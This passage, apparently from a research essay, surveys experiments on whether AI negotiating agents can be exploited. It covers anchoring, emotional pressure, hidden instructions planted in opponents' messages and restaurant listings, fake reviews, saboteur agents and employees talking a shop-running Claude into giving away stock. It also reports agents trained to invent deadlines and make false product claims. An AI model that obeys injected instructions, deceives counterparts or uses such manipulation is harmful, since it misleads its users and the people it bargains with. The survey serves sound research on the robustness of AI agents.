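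This game has the same structure as Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one player commits and the other gives in, and each player prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the opponent commits with probability *c*, a player earns 99(1 − *c*) on average by committing and *c* + 50(1 − *c*) by staying flexible. In this equilibrium the two amounts must be equal, so *c* = 0.98. Both players then commit in 96% of negotiations, which fail, and each earns about 2 on average.

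If the committed demand is 60 instead of 99, a flexible player gets 40 when it gives in, so it has less reason to risk committing. In the random equilibrium, each player commits only 20% of the time, 4% of negotiations fail, and each player earns 48 on average. Extreme commitments are therefore most profitable when few others use them. If many people tell their AI negotiators to demand nearly everything, those negotiators will mostly fail to make deals with one another, although each may still do very well against a flexible counterpart.

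## Experiments that manipulate AI negotiators

An AI negotiator can get a small share of the surplus without making a mistake, so researchers looking for a blind spot have to show that an opponent can lead it into a blunder. They have tried extreme prices, begging, hidden instructions, lies and betrayal. In the attack on KataGo, a player that loses to amateurs beat a program stronger than any human in nearly every game. Some experiments on AI negotiators have involved weak attackers, some have had leading models as victims, and some have produced heavy losses, but few have combined all three.

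### Opening prices and final offers

In human bargaining, a high first offer tends to lead to a high final price, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues looked for it in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), using GPT-4, the best negotiator of the four models they tested. In 100 games, one copy of GPT-4 sold an item to another. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40 units of play money, the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80, and each side knew only its own figure. Games with higher opening prices usually had higher final prices, with a rank correlation of 0.716 (1 would mean that both prices put the games in the same order).

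Anchoring may explain only part of this. A seller with higher costs has good reason both to open higher and to hold out for more, so opening offers and final prices would be somewhat correlated even if both sides bargained perfectly. The offers made during the games are better evidence of a weakness. Both sides tended to propose a price close to the average of their own last offer and the other side's.

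An opponent could exploit a buyer that followed this rule exactly. Suppose the bicycle seller asks for $990 and the buyer offers $700. If the seller keeps repeating $990, the buyer's next offers are $845, $917.50 and $953.75, approaching $990. The seller needs no skill or information about the buyer. But GPT-4 only tended to follow the rule, and the sellers in these games also moved towards the middle. GPT-4 might have responded differently to a seller who refused to move.

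GPT-4 also made a clear mistake as a buyer. When its limit was about ten times the seller's cost, it answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% in ordinary games. Accepting the first price would have been better whatever the seller planned to do. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. This blunder is like KataGo's, but it isn't clear that an opponent could cause it on purpose, since a seller doesn't choose the buyer's limit.

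GPT-4's response to a final offer depended on how familiar the game was. In the classic ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 units, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 accepted almost every offer above zero, so a proposer could keep 9. Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn at the start, which should make no difference to the last decision. In this longer version, GPT-4 refused small offers more often than large ones. GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning for the classic version, so it may have remembered the textbook answer instead of working it out. An opponent who counts on such a model giving in could therefore fail when the game looks slightly different.

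*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from the software company Salesforce, also found that final prices followed opening prices. Copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, negotiated the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty, and each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to demand something in return for every concession. The table shows average results for 100 negotiations of each type. A score of 0 is the worst deal an agent could accept, and 1 is its ideal deal.

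| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited. The seller's score fell slightly, but the drop was small enough to be chance. The agents understood the lists, since by the middle of the negotiation they had usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning. But sellers used this knowledge mainly to give buyers what they wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost no extra money in return.

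Unlike KataGo, which misjudged rings of stones, the sellers judged the buyer correctly, but they didn't use that knowledge to get a better deal. Making the agents write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer didn't help. The failure rate rose from 13% to 20% in negotiations where both sides had lists, and the deals were no more efficient.

The opening price predicted the final price well in 123 deals for one type of car, while the weight either side put on price predicted it poorly. However, the opening prices arose in normal play, so the experiment doesn't measure what an opponent could gain by deliberately opening with an extreme price. It also couldn't produce a losing deal, because the rules barred any deal worse than walking away. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another large model. Giving the seller the list helped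 the buyer again, but they don't report whether opening prices mattered as much.

### Emotional pressure

Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 would give more to an opponent that begged. They told one of two copies to pretend to be desperate and plead for more, which increased its payoff by 20%. They told another copy to be sly and insult its opponent. When the two had to divide 100 dollars, the insulting copy got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But it earned only about 49 dollars on average, much the same as without the insults, because more games ended with no deal.

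GPT-4 was a leading model at the time, and anyone could have written the instruction to beg. But the attacker was another copy of GPT-4, so it wasn't a weak negotiator in general, and its 20% gain was modest compared with what KataGo's adversary achieved. Giving more to someone who seems desperate isn't always a mistake. A person might do it out of kindness, but an agent that does it gives away its user's money when the user hasn't chosen to be generous.

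In a few games, incompetence had a similar effect. GPT-4 once offered the weaker GPT-3.5 an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied with a trade the rules made impossible. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but in doing so ended up offering most of its money, which GPT-3.5 accepted. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that somebody could use errors like these as an attack. So far this is only an anecdote, and GPT-3.5 usually did badly. It was the worst of the four models in the games where players traded two kinds of resources.

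Researchers have since searched for emotional tactics automatically, which is closer to how KataGo's adversary found the ring. *EvoEmo* (2025) optimises a seller's use of emotion for profit. The sellers learned to invent deadlines, for example by saying the price would rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and to make false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. So someone who wants to exploit a buyer doesn't have to think of the tactics in advance. But we can't tell from the tactics alone how much the buyers lost.

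Emotion made a much bigger difference in *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), though mostly by preventing deals. Five widely used models bargained over 350 real consumer products, with each side assigned one of six emotions. Angry buyers reached a deal in only 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 28.91% for happy buyers, so an angry buyer would have to gain about 74 times as much per deal to do equally well on average. Happy buyers did pay more than fearful ones.

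These results are weak evidence of how well a neutral agent would resist an emotional opponent. Luca and colleagues found that the buyer's own emotion was the main influence on whether it accepted an offer, while the seller's emotion mainly affected how the two sides made concessions. An attacker can't normally write its opponent's instructions, so it couldn't set the buyer's emotion this way.

### Instructions hidden in messages

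A language model reads its owner's instructions and its opponent's messages as text, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, the opponent writes a message that the model treats as an instruction.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 253 people, recruited from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then bargained with one another over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The paper first puts the number of negotiations at about 120,000 and later at more than 180,000.

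The agent that got the most for itself used hidden instructions to make its opponents reveal their private positions. It then pressured them whenever they offered less than they had revealed they could offer. A bargainer can lose as much from such a leak as from a bad decision, even if it bargains sensibly from then on.

The result is less like the KataGo attack because it doesn't show a weak model beating a leading one. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that was never among the strongest. The winning agent's creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large businesses. Vaccaro and colleagues give the agent's rank but not how much more it earned than the others. The agent combined hidden instructions with an ordinary negotiating technique, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

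The injecting agent also ranked in the bottom 4% for how satisfied its opponents were, which kept it from winning the competition overall. The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation and had instructions to keep its plans private. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for what it got for itself. The privacy instructions didn't stop it from bargaining well, but we can't tell from its ranking whether they worked against the injecting agent.

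The competition also suggests that making an agent tougher has drawbacks in ordinary negotiations. Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals but got less from each one. Agents with more dominant instructions got more from each deal but created less total value for the two sides.

### False claims and crowded markets

Most experiments pair one buyer with one seller, but a shopping agent may face hundreds of competing sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' AI agents search for a restaurant, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents, and accept an offer. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 restaurants.

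In the simulation, a meal has value to the customer only if it meets every request. Suppose a customer wants an outdoor table and two dishes that cost $20 on average. The simulation values a meal that meets both requests at twice the average price, or $40. A customer who pays $18 for that meal gains $22, but loses $18 if the restaurant has no outdoor tables. An agent that believes a false claim can therefore make a losing deal.

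The researchers gave some restaurants false descriptions, which included fake awards, invented reviews, warnings that nearby competitors had caused food poisoning, and hidden instructions to choose the restaurant or avoid its rivals. According to Microsoft Research's own summary of the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest hidden instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative restaurant when it used hidden instructions. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

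The vulnerable models lost almost as completely as KataGo did, and the attacker needed only a few lines of text. But GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, and Sonnet 4, a stronger model, was not fooled. GPT-OSS-20b was fooled even though it came out after Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 faced only manipulations written in advance, so it is unclear how it would do against an attacker who kept looking for a trick that works on it. The repaired Go programs also stopped the attacks they had been trained on before new adversaries beat them.

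Restaurants could also benefit from a weakness without lying. Bansal and colleagues report that all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A mediocre restaurant could therefore take business from better ones by answering first. This may be the closest match in these experiments to a weak opponent exploiting a capable system, because the restaurant needs no skill and a customer's agent could avoid the mistake by waiting for a second offer. The customer usually only misses a better deal, because the first offer may still be worth accepting.

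Having more restaurants to choose from made the agents' choices worse. When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to do very little reasoning, so its figure probably understates what it can do. One kind of robustness doesn't guarantee another, since Sonnet 4 resisted manipulation much better than GPT-4o but its customers lost far more when there were more restaurants.

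Bansal and colleagues suspect the two problems are connected. An agent with more options starts more conversations with unsuitable restaurants, so the first offers it gets are more likely to be poor. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. A seller might be able to exploit this by filling the search results with irrelevant businesses, though the experiment didn't test this.

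### Betrayal and sabotage

Mukobi and colleagues tested whether language models can protect a peaceful agreement in Welfare Diplomacy, their version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards countries for disarming. Each year a country earns points equal to its supply centres (valuable provinces) minus its military units. A country with five centres and two units earns three points. It could earn five by disbanding both units, but its neighbours could then take its centres.

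Of the models tested in 2023, GPT-4 achieved the highest joint welfare when copies of the same model controlled all seven countries. Mukobi and colleagues then gave one country to an exploiter. It played like the others until they had mostly disarmed or three game years had passed, then switched to a program trained for ordinary Diplomacy and seized the other countries' centres. Once it had more than ten centres or only two years were left, it disarmed and collected its points.

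A single exploiter could profit by betraying the other countries. They kept disarming while their neighbours behaved aggressively, and they still believed the exploiter was peaceful long after it had attacked. A human player would probably have noticed the aggression sooner.

This exploiter was weak only in the sense that if every country used its strategy, they achieved less joint welfare than seven ordinary copies of GPT-4, much as two Bullies do badly against each other in Chicken. But its attacks came from a specialised program that was good at conquest. Instructing language models to exploit the others worked much less well. The researchers also ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023, but nobody appears to have published the same test with a current one.

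*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in five-party negotiations where one party secretly tries to prevent any deal. The parties negotiate over a project with five issues, such as budget and location, and four options for each. In the main version, only eight to ten of the 1,024 possible deals are acceptable to all four honest parties. A deal needs only four votes, so the saboteur succeeds only if at least one honest party also votes no. The table shows the results when all five parties used the same model. The last column counts deals that some party accepted even though it would have been better off with no deal.

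| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Share of those deals that were worse than no deal for a party that accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |

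Reasoning before acting greatly reduced the number of losing deals for the two models tested with and without it. The saboteur didn't gain from those deals, since it wanted no deal at all. Over half the games with the reasoning versions of Grok and Gemini ended without a deal, but some of those talks might have failed without a saboteur, because two of the honest parties had instructions to bargain hard.

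Sarker and colleagues then let the agents rate how far they trusted one another after each game and use these ratings in the next. By the fifth game, Grok and Gemini agents gave the saboteur the lowest rating in at least 82.5% of cases, but identifying the saboteur didn't significantly increase the number of deals. In about 90% of the failed Gemini games, a single hard bargainer voted with the saboteur against a deal that every honest party could accept, which blocked it. These bargainers usually knew which party they shouldn't trust, but recognised in only 0.8% of cases that their own vote would decide the result.

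Explicit advice on how to use the ratings helped Grok. In a version with one hard bargainer, its rate of agreement rose from 45.5% without any ratings to as much as 68.5%. The advice brought no significant improvement when the ratings were random, so Grok needed both accurate ratings and the advice. In its best setting, Gemini had rated the other negotiators more accurately than Grok had, but it gained less. In the main version, the advice made no significant difference to Gemini.

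The saboteur normally ran on the same model as its victims, so it was not a weaker opponent. All of these models are faster, cheaper versions rather than their makers' strongest. Like the Salesforce study, the experiment found agents that identified the important facts but failed to act on them. Grok's improvement suggests that better instructions can sometimes fix this kind of failure, whereas the Go programs' weakness persisted through years of extra training.

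### Customers who push for discounts

People with no special training have also talked AI systems into bad deals. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Anthropic's newest model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees persuaded Claude to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give some items away. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claude announced it would end them, but was offering them again within days.

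A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had also given it better tools and procedures, so the improvement didn't come from the models alone. The Wall Street Journal then tried a similar shop in its newsroom. Reporters got it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. In an updated version, a second AI agent supervised the first, but reporters fooled both with forged company documents.

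These shops resemble Kellin Pelrine's wins against KataGo more than most laboratory tests do, because people beat a leading model without a computer's help. The sums were small but enough to turn a profitable business into a failing one. But many people kept trying for weeks, and stories about the tricks that worked don't show how many others failed. The model was also allowed to give goods away, and a minimum price enforced by ordinary code would probably have prevented many of the losses.

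## Whether weaker negotiators beat stronger ones

The adversary that beat KataGo also lost to amateurs, which shows that it was the weaker player overall. The attacks on AI negotiators haven't shown that the attackers were weaker negotiators. Many of the attackers were copies of the models they attacked, and nobody checked whether the reporters who emptied a shop run by Claude would have done badly against an ordinary shopkeeper.

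### What the cycle would look like in bargaining

To find the same cycle in bargaining, researchers would need an opponent that takes an unusually large share from a strong negotiator but does badly against ordinary negotiators. The table gives an invented example, where each figure is the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed talks as zero.

| | Ordinary seller | Strong seller |
|---|---|---|
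| **Ordinary buyer** | 50% | 30% |
| **Exploiting buyer** | 20% | 80% |

The strong seller does better than the ordinary seller against ordinary buyers, but much worse against the exploiting buyer. A buyer that took 80% from both sellers would be good at buying in general, rather than exploiting a weakness specific to the strong seller.

Failed talks have to count as zero, because a buyer that gets 80% of the surplus in one negotiation out of ten, and no deal in the others, averages only 8%. The exploiter and the strong negotiator also have to bargain with each other. If two buyers each face the same seller, the results show which is the better buyer, but not what would happen if one had to sell to the other.

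Even a complete cycle wouldn't prove that the victim has a blind spot, because a buyer that never moves from an extreme demand can do well against a strong seller that makes no mistake. Researchers would also have to show that the victim had a better reply available, given what it knew.

### A tournament of five models

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament that could reveal such a cycle. Five language models each bargained with every other model and with a copy of themselves, as buyer and as seller. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, making 15,000 negotiations in all. For 400 products, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so both could gain from a deal. For the other 200, any deal would make at least one side worse off.

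The table shows each model's average share of the surplus for the 400 products, again counting failed talks as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers generally did better than buyers, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the rule that the seller names the first price. The top two models came first and second in both roles, while the order of the other three changed between roles.

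If a weaker model had found a trick that works on o3, the strongest model, it should have got an unusually large share of the surplus when buying from o3. In completed deals with o3 as the seller, another copy of o3 got 32.3% of the surplus and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 11.6%. o3's overall average implies that the other three buyers got about 24% on average. One of them could have done better than that, but there is no sign that a weaker model beat o3. The largest share any buyer got from any seller was the 61.8% that o3 got from DeepSeek-V3.

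As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price faster than they did. It made a deal in 95.6% of cases, so its high opening price rarely prevented a deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it made the fewest deals and got the smallest share.

Some negotiators blundered on the 200 products with no good deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The average across all of o3's opponents was 5%, while no other buyer caused such losses more than 0.4% of the time on average. o3 itself rarely agreed to a losing deal. The strongest negotiator, o3, therefore led weaker ones into blunders, unlike in Go, where a weak player did this to a strong one.

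The tournament is limited evidence because none of the models searched for a weakness in a particular opponent. People played KataGo for years without exploiting the ring, so a tournament of ordinary players would probably have missed that weakness too. All five models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Stronger and weaker versions of Claude

Capability also helped when the models traded real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each agent could spend $100, and the employees couldn't intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and later carried out the trades from one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance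 of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew about the difference.

In the mixed runs, 44 items sold once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Using 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs, Anthropic estimated that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are roughly 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. Some of the advantage may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better, because the agents chose whom to trade with.

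The employees didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. People may therefore be slow to notice if someone is exploiting their agent.

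Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found that the instruction gave sellers no significant benefit. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less either.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a second experiment, in which employees sent agents to exchange books. According to Clubic, 201 employees from six offices took part. Anthropic then repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did. Clubic reports that using Opus instead of Haiku raised an agent's score by 0.12, while telling the agent to be ruthless instead of cooperative raised it by 0.02.

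These scores measure how well the agent did by Claude's ranking of the books, not how much it took from others. Two people with different tastes can both gain from a swap. The agents had only a short chat to learn what each person liked. When comparing two books, they picked the one the person preferred 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic concluded that this limited knowledge of people's tastes hurt the market's results more than poor trading did.

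Anthropic notes that its results from the first market are similar to those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which studied how a model's size affects its ability to negotiate. But a stronger model can do better on average and still have a blind spot, as KataGo did. Anthropic's markets were not especially adversarial, and an instruction can matter much more when it targets a weakness, as the hidden instructions in the MIT competition did.

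### Simple programs that did better than language models

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* that simple programs gained more in a trading game than people or language models did. At first sight, weak negotiators seem to have beaten stronger ones.

Groups of three players traded coloured chips. Everyone knew that a green chip was worth $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. If the first player trades it for the second player's green chip, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40.

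The simple programs, called Bayesian agents, tracked how much the other players might value their chips. If a player rejected an offer, the program ruled out any values that would have made the offer profitable for that player. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, accounting for the chance that somebody would accept.

Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, groups of people achieved 59% and groups of GPT-4o agents 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both.

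However, the Bayesian agents never played against people or language models, because all three members of a group were always of the same type. The scores also add up the gains of the whole group. They are evidence that three Bayesian agents trade efficiently with one another, but not that one of them could take money from GPT-4o.

A Bayesian agent might even do badly in a mixed group. It accepts any trade that brings it an immediate gain, so an opponent could offer it one cent and keep the rest of the profit. It also makes proposals as if others would accept any gain, whereas people sometimes turn down offers that seem unfair. The researchers wrote the program for this particular game and don't expect it to work as well in real negotiations. Its results show specialised skill and can't reveal a blind spot in an opponent it never met.

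The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Qian and colleagues warn that a more demanding opponent could exploit this habit. But the experiment didn't include such an opponent, and both models were from 2024.

### A small model trained to buy

Training for the task can also make a small model a strong negotiator. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer from Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training. The two bargained over the prices of real Amazon products for at most six rounds, and each had a private price limit.

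The buyer scored its share of the surplus if it made a deal, zero if it didn't, and −1 if it offered more than its limit. It learned by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of replies that lead to higher scores more likely. Training took 60 rounds of 512 negotiations, or about 31,000 in total.

The untrained model tended to open close to its limit. In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open much lower. The seller then began to walk away, and the number of deals fell to its lowest point. The buyer briefly raised its opening offers, then lowered them again, but now it made a deal in about 90% of the cases where one was possible. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its growing skill at persuasion. Conversations also became longer in this period, so better timing of its concessions might explain part of the improvement.

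The table compares its average score with those of two other buyers. The version of GPT-5.4 shown here reasons at length before each reply.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-30B told to beg | 0.695 | 0.380 | −0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 | −0.274 |

In the first two rows, the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 each negotiated with the same seller, not with each other. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models give away too much to a begging seller out of artificial empathy. The scores don't support this explanation for GPT-5.4. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.022, which could be chance, and the trained buyer's by 0.071. The trained buyer was already far ahead with an ordinary seller, and begging narrowed its lead.

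Begging didn't help the seller against GPT-5.4 either. Including failed talks, the seller got about 51% of the surplus when it begged and about 52% when it didn't. Begging had helped against GPT-4 in the 2024 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues. The two experiments used different games and different beggars, but begging seems to have worked less well on the newer model.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer made a deal 77% of the time and got 70% of the surplus on average. If that 70% covers only completed deals, its score should be about 0.54, not the published 0.695. Its score against GPT-5.4 has the same problem and should be about 0.31. With these corrections, the trained buyer would still be ahead in both rows, but the seller's begging would have hurt it even more.

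The two models negotiated with each other only with GPT-5.4 as the seller. The trained buyer, a much smaller model, got about twice as much from GPT-5.4 as GPT-5.4 got from a copy of itself. An exploiter like the one that beat KataGo should do badly against ordinary opponents, but the trained buyer did even better against the ordinary seller. It also scored about twice as much as GPT-5.4 against both sellers, though it had trained against only one. This suggests that it is good at buying in general and that its small size doesn't make it a weak negotiator.

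The experiment reveals more about a possible weakness in the ordinary seller. In one example, a cologne was listed at $70. The seller could accept as little as $23.24, and the buyer could pay up to $56. When the untrained buyer opened at $50, the seller asked for $60 and ended up with the full $56. When the trained buyer opened at $10, the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30 and later accepted that price.

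Anyone could open at $10, so this might be a blind spot that needs no skill to exploit. But two conversations are too few to show that the low opening caused the low price. The failed talks during training also suggest that opening low didn't work reliably by itself.

### Training against one fixed opponent

Like KataGo's adversary, the trained buyer learned by playing a single fixed opponent repeatedly. But Liu and colleagues were trying to produce a good negotiator, so they deliberately blocked some exploits that someone looking for a blind spot would have wanted to keep. If the seller tried to accept a price below its limit, the simulation intercepted the reply, so that the buyer would learn to persuade the seller instead of profiting from its errors.

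In a second training experiment, Bergemann and colleagues trained two small versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to bargain with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that was kept fixed. The small models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they made fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then brought the number of deals back up, while their share of the surplus fell.

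The learner's share didn't grow as it practised against GPT-4.1, though it should have if the learner had found a blind spot. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4.1 is robust. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward they used, which didn't distinguish between sensibly refusing a bad deal and foolishly accepting one. The models therefore learned to close deals, and a different reward might have led them to find a profitable trick.

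These buyers and sellers also had to learn about their opponent from its messages and offers, whereas KataGo's adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. Someone attacking an open-weight negotiating model could run a copy of it, try several messages, and send the one that got the best reply.

None of the experiments in this section trained an opponent solely to beat one leading negotiator and then tested it against ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer comes closest, but it did well against every type of seller they tried except one told to refuse almost every offer. Against that seller, the trained buyer averaged 0.117 and GPT-5.4 scored close to zero. But the seller hardly exploited GPT-5.4, because they made a deal in only about 7% of cases and the seller got almost none of the surplus either.

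## Training and the range of opponents seen in it

Training an opponent to beat one leading negotiator is most likely to succeed if the negotiator has the kind of weakness that KataGo had. The fourth premise of the argument for transfer, that AI negotiators share the cause of the Go programs' weakness, implies that it does. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness in Go, because a program and its copy can share a mistake that neither learns to exploit.

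A position from the board game Diplomacy shows how such a mistake could persist through training. In a two-player version of the game, France is in a strong position unless Austria chooses one of two combinations of orders, which drive out a French unit. A program that picked Austria's orders at random would find one of these combinations about once in a million tries. If it never finds one in self-play, France keeps doing well from that position, and both copies of the program learn to rate it as good for France. More self-play only reinforces the mistake. An opponent playing Austria who knows the right orders could then lead the program into that position and beat it.

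### Text, feedback and deals

Developers train language-model negotiators differently from Go and poker programs. They first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text by many people. They then tune it to be helpful, often by rewarding the replies that people prefer. Some researchers add reinforcement learning on negotiations, as with the small buyer model that did better than GPT-5.4.

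The text that language models are trained on is a good reason to doubt the fourth premise, because it includes people haggling, lying, pleading poverty and warning each other about swindles. Self-play from scratch might never produce a seller who begs, because begging works only on someone who responds to it. A language model is trained on examples of begging before it ever negotiates.

But human records have gaps too. Large rings of stones rarely occur in human Go games, so a program that learned only from those games would have seen few of them. Most text about bargaining describes people dealing with other people, who had no reason to hide instructions for a language model in their messages, and few of whom were looking for weaknesses in any AI system. A model that learns to predict text also learns to imitate both buyers who fall for swindles and buyers who spot them. And a model can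 recognise a situation without responding well, like the sellers in the Salesforce study who identified the buyer's priorities and then gave in to them.

Tuning for helpfulness may add a weakness that Go programs never had. KataGo was never rewarded for pleasing its opponent, but an assistant is trained to please the person who writes to it, and in a negotiation that person is often on the other side. This might explain why GPT-4 gave more to a copy of itself that begged and why Claude kept giving discounts in Anthropic's shop. The idea is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it. Begging didn't help a seller facing the newer GPT-5.4, and none of the experiments compared the same model before and after such tuning.

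### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy lies between Go and bargaining. In the full game, seven countries compete for supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another country's attack. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the rules prevent any player from winning without help, so players have to form alliances even though only one of them can win. The two-player version is purely competitive, like Go, so researchers can try the same training method with and without a need for cooperation.

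*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play to play Diplomacy without messages between players ("no-press"). A player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations of orders, so DORA's network proposes a short list, and DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among the combinations on it. To avoid overlooking strong moves, DORA also tries changing good orders in one part of the map and adds the best resulting combination to the list. Using this step in training raised the program's rating by 96 points in the two-player game, compared with 29 points when it tried random orders.

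In that game, DORA scored an average of 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck. An exploiter trained against a frozen copy of DORA then won 90.5% of its games. So DORA, like KataGo, was stronger than the best human players but still lost heavily to a specialised opponent. However, the exploiter started from DORA's own networks, so it probably wasn't a weak player in general. It also had an easier task than KataGo's adversary because both sides move at once. A sound strategy in such a game has to be unpredictable, but an exploiter facing a fixed program doesn't need to be.

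A different problem arose in the seven-player game. The table shows results for four programs: DORA, a second DORA trained separately, a version that started from human games, and SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games. One copy of a program played against six copies of another, so equally good players would score 14.3% each.

| Program A | Program B | One A among six Bs | One B among six As |
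|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Version started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| Version started from human games | DORA | 3.2% | 2.2% |

DORA did badly among SearchBots, and SearchBot did even worse among DORAs. The two DORAs couldn't cooperate with each other either, although they differed only in the random numbers used in training. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that an attack and the support for it must match exactly. If both allies expect to attack, neither gives support and both attacks may fail. Each way of deciding who attacks and who supports works among players who share it, so separate training runs can settle on different equilibria.

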